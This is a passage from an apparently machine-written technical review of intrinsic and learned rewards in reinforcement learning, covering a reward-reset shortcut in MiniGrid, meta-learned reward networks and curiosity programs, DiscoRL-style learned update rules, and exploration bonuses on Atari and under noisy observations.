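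Metoyer had predicted in the protocol that learning would collapse if the first press had a positive payoff. He then trained new agents from scratch, 20 with the reset and 20 without. The average learning-curve area was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it, and the number of solved seeds fell from 20 to 4. Agents given only the task reward had scored 0.286, so with the reset, adding the searched reward harmed learning. The evidence for this harm is a little weaker than the evidence for the collapse, because the agents given only the task reward had different seeds and Metoyer had not planned to test that comparison.

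Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so they had not simply learned to press it all the time. Their behaviour was still quite random, whereas agents without the reset had settled on a definite way of solving the task.

The reward itself partly explains this result. Pressing the button empties the pickup, drop and toggle needs, which never refill, so the agent gets no further reward for picking up the key or opening the door in that episode. An untrained agent that acts at random has about a 95% chance of pressing the button within its first 20 steps, so it usually uses up these rewards before it reaches the door. That removes most of the help that the searched reward gave, but does not explain why agents did worse than with the task reward alone.

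### When solving the task is still the best plan

Even with the button, an agent earns the most reward by pressing it and then solving the task. In DoorKey, an agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.64. One that presses the button and then takes 17 steps to reach the goal earns about 0.64 for the press and 0.97 for the goal, or roughly 1.6. The collapse is therefore a failure of learning, since solving the task still brings a higher reward.

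In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer established this more carefully for the hand-designed reward. Its three needs each have a weight of 1, so it can never total more than 0.75 in an episode, with or without the reset. On each of 200 DoorKey layouts, pressing the button once or twice and solving the task by the shortest route earned at least 1.46, even after discounting. Yet agents solved DoorKey in only 2 of 80 runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridorS3R1, a smaller version of the held-out task, they solved 0 of 20 with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

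Metoyer suggests that an agent acting almost at random already presses often enough to keep its needs low. It therefore collects nearly all the intrinsic reward available without learning the task. The remaining intrinsic reward comes in small, immediate amounts for pressing at the right moments, and these may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. PPO may make this worse because it rescales its learning signal within each batch of experience, so frequent presses affect how much an occasional success counts. The recorded behaviour fits this account, but none of the experiments isolates the cause. A different learner, or PPO with different settings, might not fail in the same way.

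A charge for each press brought the task back. These are the results for the hand-designed reward in DoorKey, with needs refilling at 1/160 per step:

| Price per press | Seeds solved | Learning-curve area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.147 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.601 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.816 |
| No reset available | 20 of 20 | 0.901 |

A penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for PPO to recover, even though the first press earns 0.75, because an agent that solves the task relieves most of its needs along the way. For an ideal planner in a simplified version of DoorKey, the button added only about 0.012 to what the agent could earn without it, so even a penalty slightly above that made pressing a mistake. An agent that chooses actions at random presses about 91 times in a full-length episode, so it loses about 9 at a penalty of 0.1. Metoyer had predicted that at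 this penalty PPO would keep pressing and solve only about 3 of 20 seeds, so the recovery was a surprise. Learning was still slower than without the button.

Nobody has tried adding a penalty for shortcuts to the reward found by search, and a designer can penalize only the shortcuts they know about. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* recommends including such shortcuts in the environments used for the search, along with tasks that have different structures.

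For example, suppose a candidate gives views, pickups and toggles a weight of 0.3 each, and gives drops a weight of −1 with no relief and no refill. The drop need then stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does in the original tasks. It adds −0.25 to V both before and after every step, so it never affects the reward in those tasks. But V starts at 0.25 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.025, so a press at the start gives the agent a reward of −0.025 instead of a positive one. Once the agent has relieved its other needs, the reward for a press is −0.25.

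Both searches could have drawn candidates like this. Without a reset action, though, a weight of −1 on this inert need produces the same rewards as a weight of 0, so it gives no advantage in the search. With the reset included, the two weights would produce different rewards, and the search could favour the one that penalises tampering. Whether PPO would then learn to leave the button alone is untested.

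## Learned rewards and curiosity programs carried to new tasks

The rewards described so far have only a few adjustable numbers, so their designers could try many settings and keep the best. In 2020, two research groups published ways to search much larger sets of possible rewards. One group trained a neural network to compute the reward, and the other tested thousands of short curiosity programs. Both found rewards that still helped after large changes to the agent or its environment. More recent searches cover whole learning rules, some of which work on a wide range of new tasks, though none works on every task.

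### Training a reward network over whole lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, to compute the intrinsic reward. At every step, the network takes in the latest state, action and task reward, and outputs the intrinsic reward as a single number. The memory lets this number depend on everything that has happened in the agent's lifetime, which spans hundreds of episodes. The agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone.

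Training the network takes five steps:

1. Pick a task at random and create a new agent with a random policy.
2. Let the agent act for a while, then update its policy by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely if they led to more intrinsic reward.
3. Calculate how a small change in each of the network's weights would have changed the updated policy, and how that would have affected the task reward. This derivative is called the meta-gradient.
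4. Move the weights a little in the direction that increases task reward over the lifetime.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the lifetime ends, then start again with a new task and a new agent.

If η stands for the network's weights, θ for the policy's parameters and G for the task reward in the rest of the lifetime, the meta-gradient is

average of G × ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) × ∇_η θ

The last factor is the reward network's effect on the policy. The middle factor is the policy's effect on the probability of action a in state s, and G measures how well things went afterwards.

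For example, suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability, and only going right earns task reward. The network gives an intrinsic reward of η for going right, and η starts at 0. After the agent goes right, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 raises its preference for going right by 0.1 × 0.5 × η = 0.05η. The 0.5 is how fast the log-probability of going right rises with the preference when both actions are equally likely. If the agent then goes right again and earns a task reward of 1, the meta-gradient is 1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. This is positive, so training raises η, and future agents get an intrinsic reward for going right.

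A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many to trace in full. Zheng and colleagues therefore traced the learned reward's effects through a limited number of updates and trained a second recurrent network to estimate the task reward still to come. Training has to count later episodes because trying an unfamiliar object may reduce reward in one episode but increase it in many later ones. When they instead trained the reward network to maximize reward within single episodes, it did worse in three of their four environments.

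### Rewards that contain facts about their tasks

The four environments are small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent chooses among objects A, B and C, whose values it has to discover.

| Environment | What the lifetimes have in common | What the learned reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | One invisible goal, which stays in place for the lifetime | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going back to it |
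| Random ABC | A is worth −1 to 1, B −0.5 to 0 and C 0 to 0.5 | Trying A and C, avoiding B, then sticking with the better one |
| Key-Box | As above, but the agent needs a key to open the boxes | Collecting the key first |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Choosing the better object, but less firmly just before a swap |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward trained agents faster than either the task reward or a standard bonus for rarely visited states. The bonus kept agents exploring after they had found the goal, whereas the learned reward stopped encouraging exploration because there was never a second goal to find. In Key-Box, agents with the task reward alone never learned to open a box.

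These rewards are useful because they encode facts about the selection environments, some of which could be false elsewhere. In Random ABC, the reward network penalizes agents for approaching B, which was never worth more than 0 in training. If B became the most valuable object, an agent with the plain objective could reach it by chance and learn to return. The learned reward would probably discourage an agent from approaching B, although the network also receives the task reward as input and might respond to it. If A and C stopped swapping values, the learned reward might still push the agent away from the better object every 250 episodes. Zheng and colleagues did not test either change.

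### Reversed controls, extra moves and another learner

Zheng and colleagues tested changes to the agent and compared the learned reward with two methods that transfer a policy, MAML and RL². MAML trains a starting policy that can adapt to a new task after a few updates, while RL² trains a recurrent policy that adapts using its memory of the agent's lifetime so far.

| Change | Learned reward | Transferred policies |
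|---|---|---|
| None | Slow start, but final level close to RL² and better than MAML | Good from the start, with RL² best overall |
| Left and right reversed, up and down reversed | Still useful | Poor results from both |
| Four diagonal moves added | Still useful | No way to apply them |
| Q-learning instead of the original learner | Still useful | No way to apply them |

If nothing changes, it is better to transfer a good policy, since an agent with only a good reward must still learn how to move. The learned reward is more useful when the old policy becomes misleading or unusable. It can still work when the controls are reversed because it depends on how the agent's state changes, not on which action the agent took. The router bonuses used to test reward mapping, however, were tied to particular actions.

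Zheng and colleagues describe this as generalization to changed dynamics, which is true of reversing the controls, but the room, the objects and the range of their values stayed the same. They made all these changes in Random ABC, and only the reversed controls allowed a direct comparison with policy transfer. The diagonal moves were harmless additions, because the agent still had to reach an object to benefit from it. A reset button like Metoyer's would be a much harder test.

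### Searching for curiosity programs

A reward network only works with the kind of input it was trained on. One that takes pictures of a room as input cannot process the speed and angle of a spacecraft. In *Meta-Learning Curiosity Algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by searching for programs instead of network weights. A program might train a network to predict the agent's action, for example. In each new environment, it creates a network suited to the input, such as a convolutional network for images, with random initial weights. The program therefore transfers a way of exploring, but not what its networks learned about the old environment.

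Alet and colleagues limited programs to seven operations, which left about 52,000 after they removed duplicates and programs that could not work. They tested about half of these in a MiniGrid room with no task, scoring each program by how many different squares an agent visited in 2,500 steps. The search took the equivalent of 13 days on a single graphics processor.

The best program, called FAST, trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the resulting state. The network learns to imitate the agent's policy. The agent gets a large reward when the network's predictions for the old and new states differ greatly, which happens roughly when the agent has moved somewhere that calls for different behaviour. Thirteen of the top 16 programs were versions of this idea.

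For environments with a task, Alet and colleagues also needed a formula for combining the intrinsic reward i with the task reward r. They searched 2,500 candidate formulas on lunar lander, in which the agent lands a simulated spacecraft, and selected

combined reward = [(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

where t is the current step and T is the length of the agent's lifetime. At the start, the combined reward is exactly i. By the end, it is close to r as long as i is small. With i = 0.1 and r = 1, it rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.51 halfway through and 0.92 at the end. Because the formula uses the fraction of the lifetime that has passed, the same schedule fits short and long lifetimes.

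Alet and colleagues then ran the top 2,000 programs from the grid world on lunar lander and acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. Scores in the grid world correlated well with scores on both tasks, though the paper's main text gives no coefficient. The lowest significantly good score in the grid world was 400, and more than 90% of the programs that scored above it also did well on the other two tasks. Each program had only two runs per task, so individual scores are noisy, but the pattern covers many programs. Lunar lander is not a fully held-out task, since the formula for combining rewards came from it.

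The last test used two simulated robots, a four-legged ant and a one-legged hopper, with lifetimes 200 times as long as in the grid world. Alet and colleagues compared the top 16 programs from the grid world with three published curiosity bonuses and four weak baselines (constant intrinsic rewards of 0, −1 and 1, and random noise). The ranges span one standard deviation on either side of each group's average.

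| Intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published bonuses | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs clearly beat the weak baselines and did not differ significantly from bonuses designed by experts. This is strong evidence of transfer, because the robots have continuous movements and the grid world has only a few discrete actions. But the table doesn't directly show whether the programs beat task reward alone. Only the baseline with a constant reward of 0 tests that, and the table averages it with the other baselines.

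### New positions and new jobs for a robot arm

Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, applied a reward network to a simulated robot arm and found a clear limit to how well the network transfers. They trained it without a meta-gradient, by treating it as a reinforcement learning agent. Its actions are the rewards it gives to the robot's learner, and it earns reward when that learner does well at the task. This avoids calculating how each reward changes the learner's policy, which takes a lot of computation.

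Pappalardo and colleagues first trained a separate reward network for each of three tasks: reaching a point, closing a door and pressing a button. They trained on 50 random positions of the target or object and tested on another 50. Each new learner had only 4,000 steps, or eight attempts, to learn the task. Learners using the trained rewards succeeded as often in the new positions as in the training positions. They also succeeded more often than learners given a detailed hand-designed reward or a reward for completing the task, which produced little or no progress.

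They then trained a network on ten tasks and tested it on five others. Random policies still improved with the learned reward, but the success rate was much lower than on the training tasks. Some test tasks were the reverse of training tasks. For instance, the network was trained on opening doors and closing drawers, then tested on closing doors and opening drawers.

The success rate may have dropped because the five new tasks are harder. Pappalardo and colleagues did not train agents on those tasks with the ordinary task reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the learned reward or whether that reward did harm. They compared the reward network only with a learned advantage function, a network that directly scores how good each action was. The advantage function's success rate also fell.

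### Searching over whole learning rules

A reward network changes only what an agent tries to maximize. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a method for learning an entire update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. In DiscoRL (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues developed this approach much further.

In DiscoRL, the meta-network, a neural network, takes in an agent's rewards and predictions and determines how to update the agent. It starts out random, so its first updates are useless. Many agents then learn in different environments using the same meta-network, and a meta-gradient adjusts it to improve the agents' performance. After this training, the meta-network is fixed and can train new agents in other environments.

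Oh and colleagues trained a rule called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, then tested it on two collections not used in training. ProcGen's games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added these collections to the training set to produce Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which they had used in training. Across their benchmarks, the rules outperformed or competed with the best existing algorithms, even where the observations and actions were very different from those in training.

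*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used Disco103 to train agents that had to cooperate with a partner, with mixed results. On a navigation task, Disco103 was behind a standard multi-agent algorithm after about 131,000 steps but ahead after about a million. In Overcooked, a cooking game, its agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, while the standard algorithm's agents scored 2.99.

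In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) searched for learning rules written as ordinary code. A large language model proposes changes to five parts of an existing algorithm: how it processes observations, its targets for value estimates, its measure of error for values, its measure of error for the policy, and its exploration bonus. Each search selects the program that works best on one task. Neither DiscoRL nor RLDiscover searches only over rewards, so their transfer results cannot be credited to an intrinsic reward alone.

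Li and colleagues took a program evolved to make a simulated two-legged robot walk and tested it on eight other movement tasks. It beat their starting algorithm, their own version of soft actor-critic, on seven. The table also includes scores for public versions of soft actor-critic, which they ran with the same settings. Each score is a fraction of a reference score for its task, calculated from their results.

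| Task | Starting algorithm | Walker program | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 0.302 | 0.567 | 0.713 |
| Walker run | 0.488 | 0.579 | 0.753 |
| Quadruped walk | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.925 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.340 | 0.398 | 0.733 |
| Hopper | 0.619 | 0.412 | 0.590 |
| Walker2d | 0.647 | 0.675 | 0.779 |
| Ant | 0.467 | 0.706 | 0.509 |
| Humanoid | 0.714 | 0.993 | 0.738 |

The program beat the public version on only three of the eight tasks, so some of its success may come from fixing weaknesses in the starting algorithm. Its gains on Ant and Humanoid are more impressive because it was well ahead of both the public version and the starting algorithm on those tasks.

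The walker program did worse than the starting algorithm on Hopper, scoring 0.412 against 0.435 for the worst of the algorithm's three runs. Three runs are too few to measure the size of the loss well. A separate search on Hopper produced a program with no exploration bonus, which hints that the walker program's bonus may have caused the loss. But Li and colleagues did not test the walker program without its bonus, so any of its other four parts could be responsible.

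Programs evolved on other tasks also varied in how well they transferred. One evolved on Humanoid helped on seven of eight other tasks, and one evolved on a four-legged robot helped on six. An early program evolved on Walker2d helped on only two and cut the four-legged robot's score from 0.932 to 0.263. Li and colleagues later found a better Walker2d program but did not repeat the transfer test with it.

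They blame the early program's failure on changes it made at fixed step numbers, and recommend using the fraction of training completed instead, as the formula from Alet and colleagues does. That can't be the whole explanation, because all these runs lasted a million steps, so a fixed step came at the same fraction of training in each. Their other suggestion, that fixed constants may not suit tasks with different reward scales, is more plausible.

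### Whether more selection environments help

The most direct evidence on breadth comes from *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work had compared three sets of training tasks that differed in both number and type, so it could not separate the two effects. Jackson and colleagues drew random sets of different sizes from one large family of grid worlds, trained a learning rule on each set, and tested the rules on simplified Atari games. Rules trained on more grid worlds did better overall, and the relationship was statistically significant in three of the four games. Since the sets differed only in size, this is good evidence that the number of environments matters.

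The choice of training environments also affects how well a learned rule transfers. Jackson and colleagues built a second method that repeatedly trained the rule on the grid worlds where it fell furthest behind a standard algorithm. Although it trained only on grid worlds, the resulting rule did better on full Atari games than one trained on random levels. Random levels rarely include features such as long mazes, which require an agent to explore.

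Two larger projects found a similar pattern. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL improved as the environments grew in number, diversity and complexity, and with more experience overall. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that invent machine-learning algorithms. Agents did better with prompts tuned on a larger number of randomly generated tasks, even in areas of machine learning left out of the tuning. But the algorithms they invented often performed worse on unseen problems than on the problems used to develop them.

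A large supply of environments is not enough if they are all of one kind. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained a rule with DiscoRL's method on 16 games in which random neural networks determine what each action does and how much reward it earns. On four new games of this kind, agents trained with the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network. On six tasks designed by humans, the rule improved on its untrained version but always scored below DQN. Higher scores are better in every row:

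| Task | Untrained rule | Gaspard's rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

The random games all have four actions, last 128 steps and give feedback at every step, but in acrobot the agent must build momentum for many steps before it can reach the goal. Gaspard suggests the games may have been too similar, the training too short, or both. His rule trained on 225 million steps of experience, while Disco57 needed about 34 billion to reach its best performance. Disco103's lead on five of the six tasks therefore doesn't isolate the effect of breadth either.

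Disco103 did worse than DQN on four tasks. Two of these, Breakout and Space Invaders, are among the Atari games used to train it, so unfamiliarity with the game cannot explain those losses. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than the ones used to develop Disco103, trained for far less time, and took the game's memory as input instead of its images. A rule trained on many games can therefore do badly with a different learner, even in a familiar game.

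How much a reward program or network can store about its training environment helps explain results that the breadth of training cannot. The programs found by Alet and colleagues did well even though they came from a single grid world, and the RLDiscover programs differed from one another even though each came from a single task. A program of seven operations has little room for facts about one environment. A large reward network can learn that object B is always bad, or which movements suit a particular job, so it needs varied training tasks to keep it from relying on such facts.

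Limiting what a search stores can exclude useful facts, such as which objects mattered on the held-out task in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. None of these studies varied both the number of environments and the form of the reward, so it is still unknown how far one can make up for the other.

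## Exploration bonuses in other games and in noisy environments

The curiosity programs that Alet and colleagues found by search did about as well on two simulated robots as bonuses designed by human experts. The experts wrote their formulas by hand, so they mostly tuned the settings, such as the size of the bonus. They usually tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart, and the bonuses also became known for high scores on that game. The same bonuses barely help a strong learner on most other Atari games. Some also fail in environments with unpredictable noise, because the agent can keep earning the bonus without learning anything.

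### Three ways to compute a bonus

A count-based bonus gives more reward for states that the agent has rarely visited. A common choice is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. In a video game, almost every screen is new in some detail, which makes exact counts useless. Pseudo-counts replace them with estimates from a density model, which learns how probable each screen is given the screens so far. If ρ is the probability of the current screen and ρ′ is its probability after the model has trained on that screen once more, the pseudo-count is

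N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

When one more viewing barely changes the probability, N is large and the bonus is small. If the model records frequencies, the formula gives the true count. For example, a state seen on 3 of 10 steps has ρ = 3/10 and ρ′ = 4/11, so N = 3. Two versions of this bonus, CTS and PixelCNN, are named after their density models.

With a prediction-error bonus, a network predicts what will happen next, and the agent gets a larger reward when the prediction is worse. The best-known version, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), predicts a summary of the next screen instead of every pixel. It learns the summary by training another network to identify which action the agent took between two screens, so the summary favours details that the agent can affect.

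*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a third kind of bonus, known as RND. One network has random weights that never change, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the squared difference between their outputs. The first network's output is arbitrary, but the second network copies it better on screens like those it has trained on, so a large difference suggests that a screen is new.

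In each case, the agent learns from

reward = task reward + β × bonus

where β is a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose a key is worth 1 and the bonus averages 0.01 per step. With β = 1, the agent can earn as much from 100 steps of exploring as from the key. With β = 0.01, it would need 10,000 steps. These bonuses are meant to fade as the agent gains experience, unlike the recency bonus in the worm-eating experiment. But while they last, they can change which policy is best.

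### Montezuma's Revenge against the other games

Researchers had tested bonuses with different learners and different amounts of training, so it was hard to tell how much a bonus helped. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) combined each bonus they tested with the same learner, Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames with five seeds per game. For comparison, they trained Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration, which has no bonus and takes a random action with a small probability (1% for most of training).

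Each bonus was first tuned on Montezuma's Revenge. The newer RND did no better there than the older pseudo-count bonuses, CTS and PixelCNN. All three ended near 5,000 points, far ahead of ε-greedy, while ICM did only a little better than the agents without a bonus.

They then used the same settings on the six other Atari games that researchers had classified as hard to explore with rare rewards, and the advantage disappeared. Bonuses and ε-greedy performed about equally on most of these games, and ε-greedy was clearly better on Gravitar. An earlier workshop paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), reports that the bonuses performed about as well as ε-greedy on five of the six.

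Scores on some individual games show how uneven the effects were. These are averages after 50 million frames, a quarter of the way through training:

| Game | ε-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 636 | 954 | 991 | 951 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 19,228 | 3,708 | 5,037 | 3,332 |
| Space Invaders | 1,904 | 1,276 | 2,008 | 1,881 | 1,827 |
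| Robotank | 62 | 5 | 59 | 62 | 61 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 6,505 | 6,010 | 2,087 | 5,840 |

The last four games are easy to explore, yet CTS quadrupled the score on one and cut it to almost zero on another. Across all 60 games, Taïga and colleagues found that bonuses improved scores on a few games and reduced them by a similar amount on others. The bonuses that did best on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse on the rest. CTS lowered scores most clearly. After 10 million frames, its average score was below that of ε-greedy on 45 of the 60 games. RND's average was lower on 25, about what would be expected by chance if RND made no difference.

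The choice of tuning game might have caused this, since a game with very rare rewards favours a large bonus. To check, Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five mostly easy games: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. Scores on those games rose. On Seaquest, for instance, CTS went from 120% better than ε-greedy to 140% better. But neither bonus improved on easy games outside the tuning set, and bonuses still often did worse than ε-greedy on easy games.

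The selected weights may explain why retuning helped so little. The best β for CTS fell from 0.0005 to 0.0001, but for RND it stayed at 0.00005, so RND's weight had not been too specialized to Montezuma's Revenge. Both selected values were the smallest in the second search, so an even smaller bonus, or none, might have worked better.

When Taïga and colleagues extended training with the bonuses to a billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge.

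### How much depends on the learner

RND looked much more useful in the paper that introduced it. Burda and colleagues used PPO instead of Rainbow and trained for almost two billion frames. They also tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, labelled "dynamics error" here:

| Game | PPO alone | PPO with dynamics error | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
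| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 |

RND made a large difference on three of the six games, Montezuma's Revenge and two others. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experience and replays surprising moments more often, so it can learn from a rare success without repeating it. This fits the earlier finding that a tuned reward corrects for a particular learner's weakness. But the comparison can't isolate the cause, because Taïga and colleagues also left out additions that Burda and colleagues had made to their agent, such as estimating future task reward and future bonuses separately.

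Even on Montezuma's Revenge, the RND agent's curiosity could hinder it. To finish the first level, the agent has to save two of its four keys for the last two doors. Opening a nearer door brings an immediate reward, and the exploration bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh that reward. Once the agent had collected the rewards it knew how to get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues think these dangerous moments may have stayed novel because the agent seldom survived long enough to experience them.

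Curiosity can also work well with no task reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on 48 Atari games with prediction error as the only reward. Agents that used ICM's method of summarizing screens outscored a random player on 75% of the games. In Breakout, hitting bricks creates new patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall, so a curious agent learns to keep the ball in play. On a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones.

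Burda and colleagues propose that seeking novelty often scores well in games because designers lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, Atari games favour curious agents, and success there is weak evidence that curiosity will work in environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

### Choosing the weight β

When Taïga and colleagues tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, the best β ranged from 0.00005 for RND to 0.1 for PixelCNN. Much of this 2,000-fold range is probably due to the bonuses having different units. Prediction errors also vary in size between games and shrink during training, so many programs divide the bonus by a running estimate of its spread. This makes the sizes of the bonuses comparable but doesn't indicate whether exploring is worthwhile.

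Chen, Hong and colleagues tried to automate that decision in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). They treat balancing the task reward and the bonus as a constrained optimization problem, and adjust the bonus's weight during training so that the agent explores less once it no longer needs to. At any given time, the bonus has a single weight for the whole task. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent may know one part of its environment well and another hardly at all, so they let the weight depend on the state.

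In one study, a small network was trained to give the bonus more weight in states where a large bonus tends to precede high task reward. This method was compared with ICM at five fixed weights from 0.1 to 2 on five MiniGrid tasks, with five seeds each. No fixed weight worked reliably across tasks. The learned weights matched or beat the fixed ones on four tasks, including DoorKey-8x8, where they fell towards their minimum as the agent mastered the task.

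On the fifth task, a large empty room with a single goal, learned weights had no clear advantage. Every state leads to the same task reward of zero until the agent reaches the goal, so the method can't learn where the bonus is useful. It therefore gives the least guidance when reward is hardest to find. Nguyen and Nguyen multiply the learned weights by 0.001 but don't make clear whether they did the same to the fixed weights. If they didn't, some of the gain from learned weights could come from a smaller bonus.

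Another study from 2026 kept the bonus, its weight and the environment the same and changed only the task reward. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen used a grid with an invisible path. An agent that steps off the path returns to the start, but the path stays the same until the end of the episode, so the agent has to remember its mistakes. One of the bonuses, E3B, rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode. The table gives success rates, averaged over ten seeds, for two of the six networks they tested:

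| What the task reward is for | RetNet, no bonus | RetNet, E3B | GRU, no bonus | GRU, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the end | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Same, with a small penalty for each step off the path | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Same, with extra reward for progress along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Same, with a tiny reward for re-entering known squares | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

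The penalty is only 1/128 per step and leaves the best policy unchanged, yet without a bonus every agent stopped succeeding altogether. Exploring slightly reduced the agents' reward, and they never reached the larger reward it could lead to. The E3B bonus overcame this problem. But when the task reward already encouraged progress along the path, the same bonus was harmful in the strict sense with both networks.

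The frequency of task reward doesn't explain the difference. Malegaonkar and colleagues designed the reward for re-entering known squares to come about as often as the reward for progress, but it gives the agent no information about the path. The exploration bonus helped when the agent received this reward.

The best weight also depended on the learner. Over a tenfold range of weights, success rose from 0.300 to 0.475 for RetNet but fell from 0.175 to 0.133 for GRU, which has trouble remembering the path however much it explores. Adding E3B reduced the success of an agent with no memory from 0.06 to zero. A β tuned for one network could therefore be a bad choice for another, even on the same task.

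### Why noise keeps paying

A prediction-error bonus fades only if the agent can learn to predict what happens. For a squared error, the average bonus has two parts:

average error = (prediction − true average)² + variance of the outcome

Learning can eliminate the prediction error that comes from what the agent hasn't yet learned, but not the error that comes from randomness. Suppose one pixel on a television turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so an agent rewarded by its squared error earns 0.25 per step for as long as it watches. Now suppose the agent could instead explore 100 squares, each of which earns it 1 on the first visit and half the previous reward on each later visit. The squares can never earn it more than 200 in total, while the television would earn it 200 in 800 steps and 2,500 in 10,000 steps.

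In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) describe the useful quantity as the current prediction error minus the error that would remain after all possible learning. An ordinary prediction-error bonus in effect assumes that the remaining error is zero, which is correct only in a fully predictable world. This assumption does little harm in many video games, so a designer who tests a bonus only on those games may not notice it.

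In their *Large-Scale Study*, Burda and colleagues tested how a television affected an agent that had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, starting in the room farthest from it. With task reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With a prediction-error bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably if they trained long enough. The television took away much of the bonus's benefit, but the bonus probably didn't make the agent do worse than it would have with task reward alone, since that agent would almost certainly still have scored zero.

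Noise can have the same effect without a television. In the Atari experiments with PPO, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, a standard way to stop agents from memorizing a fixed sequence of moves. The agent with the dynamics-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether its next step would take it across, so the prediction error never went away. It scored 400 points, while PPO alone scored 2,497, so here the bonus does appear to have hurt performance.

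RND avoids part of this problem because its target is a fixed function of the screen, so the same screen always has the same target. But random images can keep producing screens the agent has never seen, and RND may reward those as novel.

Another remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues did this in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), using a network that predicts both the next observation and how uncertain that observation is. In their MiniGrid test, the "done" action switched on a noisy screen. With the screen available, an agent rewarded for prediction error alone visited far fewer states, while the agent that subtracted the estimated noise was almost unaffected. Bhaskara and Wang trained a separate network to estimate the error that will remain after training. In a small grid world with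 random transitions, their agent's predictions became more accurate than those of agents that used prediction error, visit counts or RND.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

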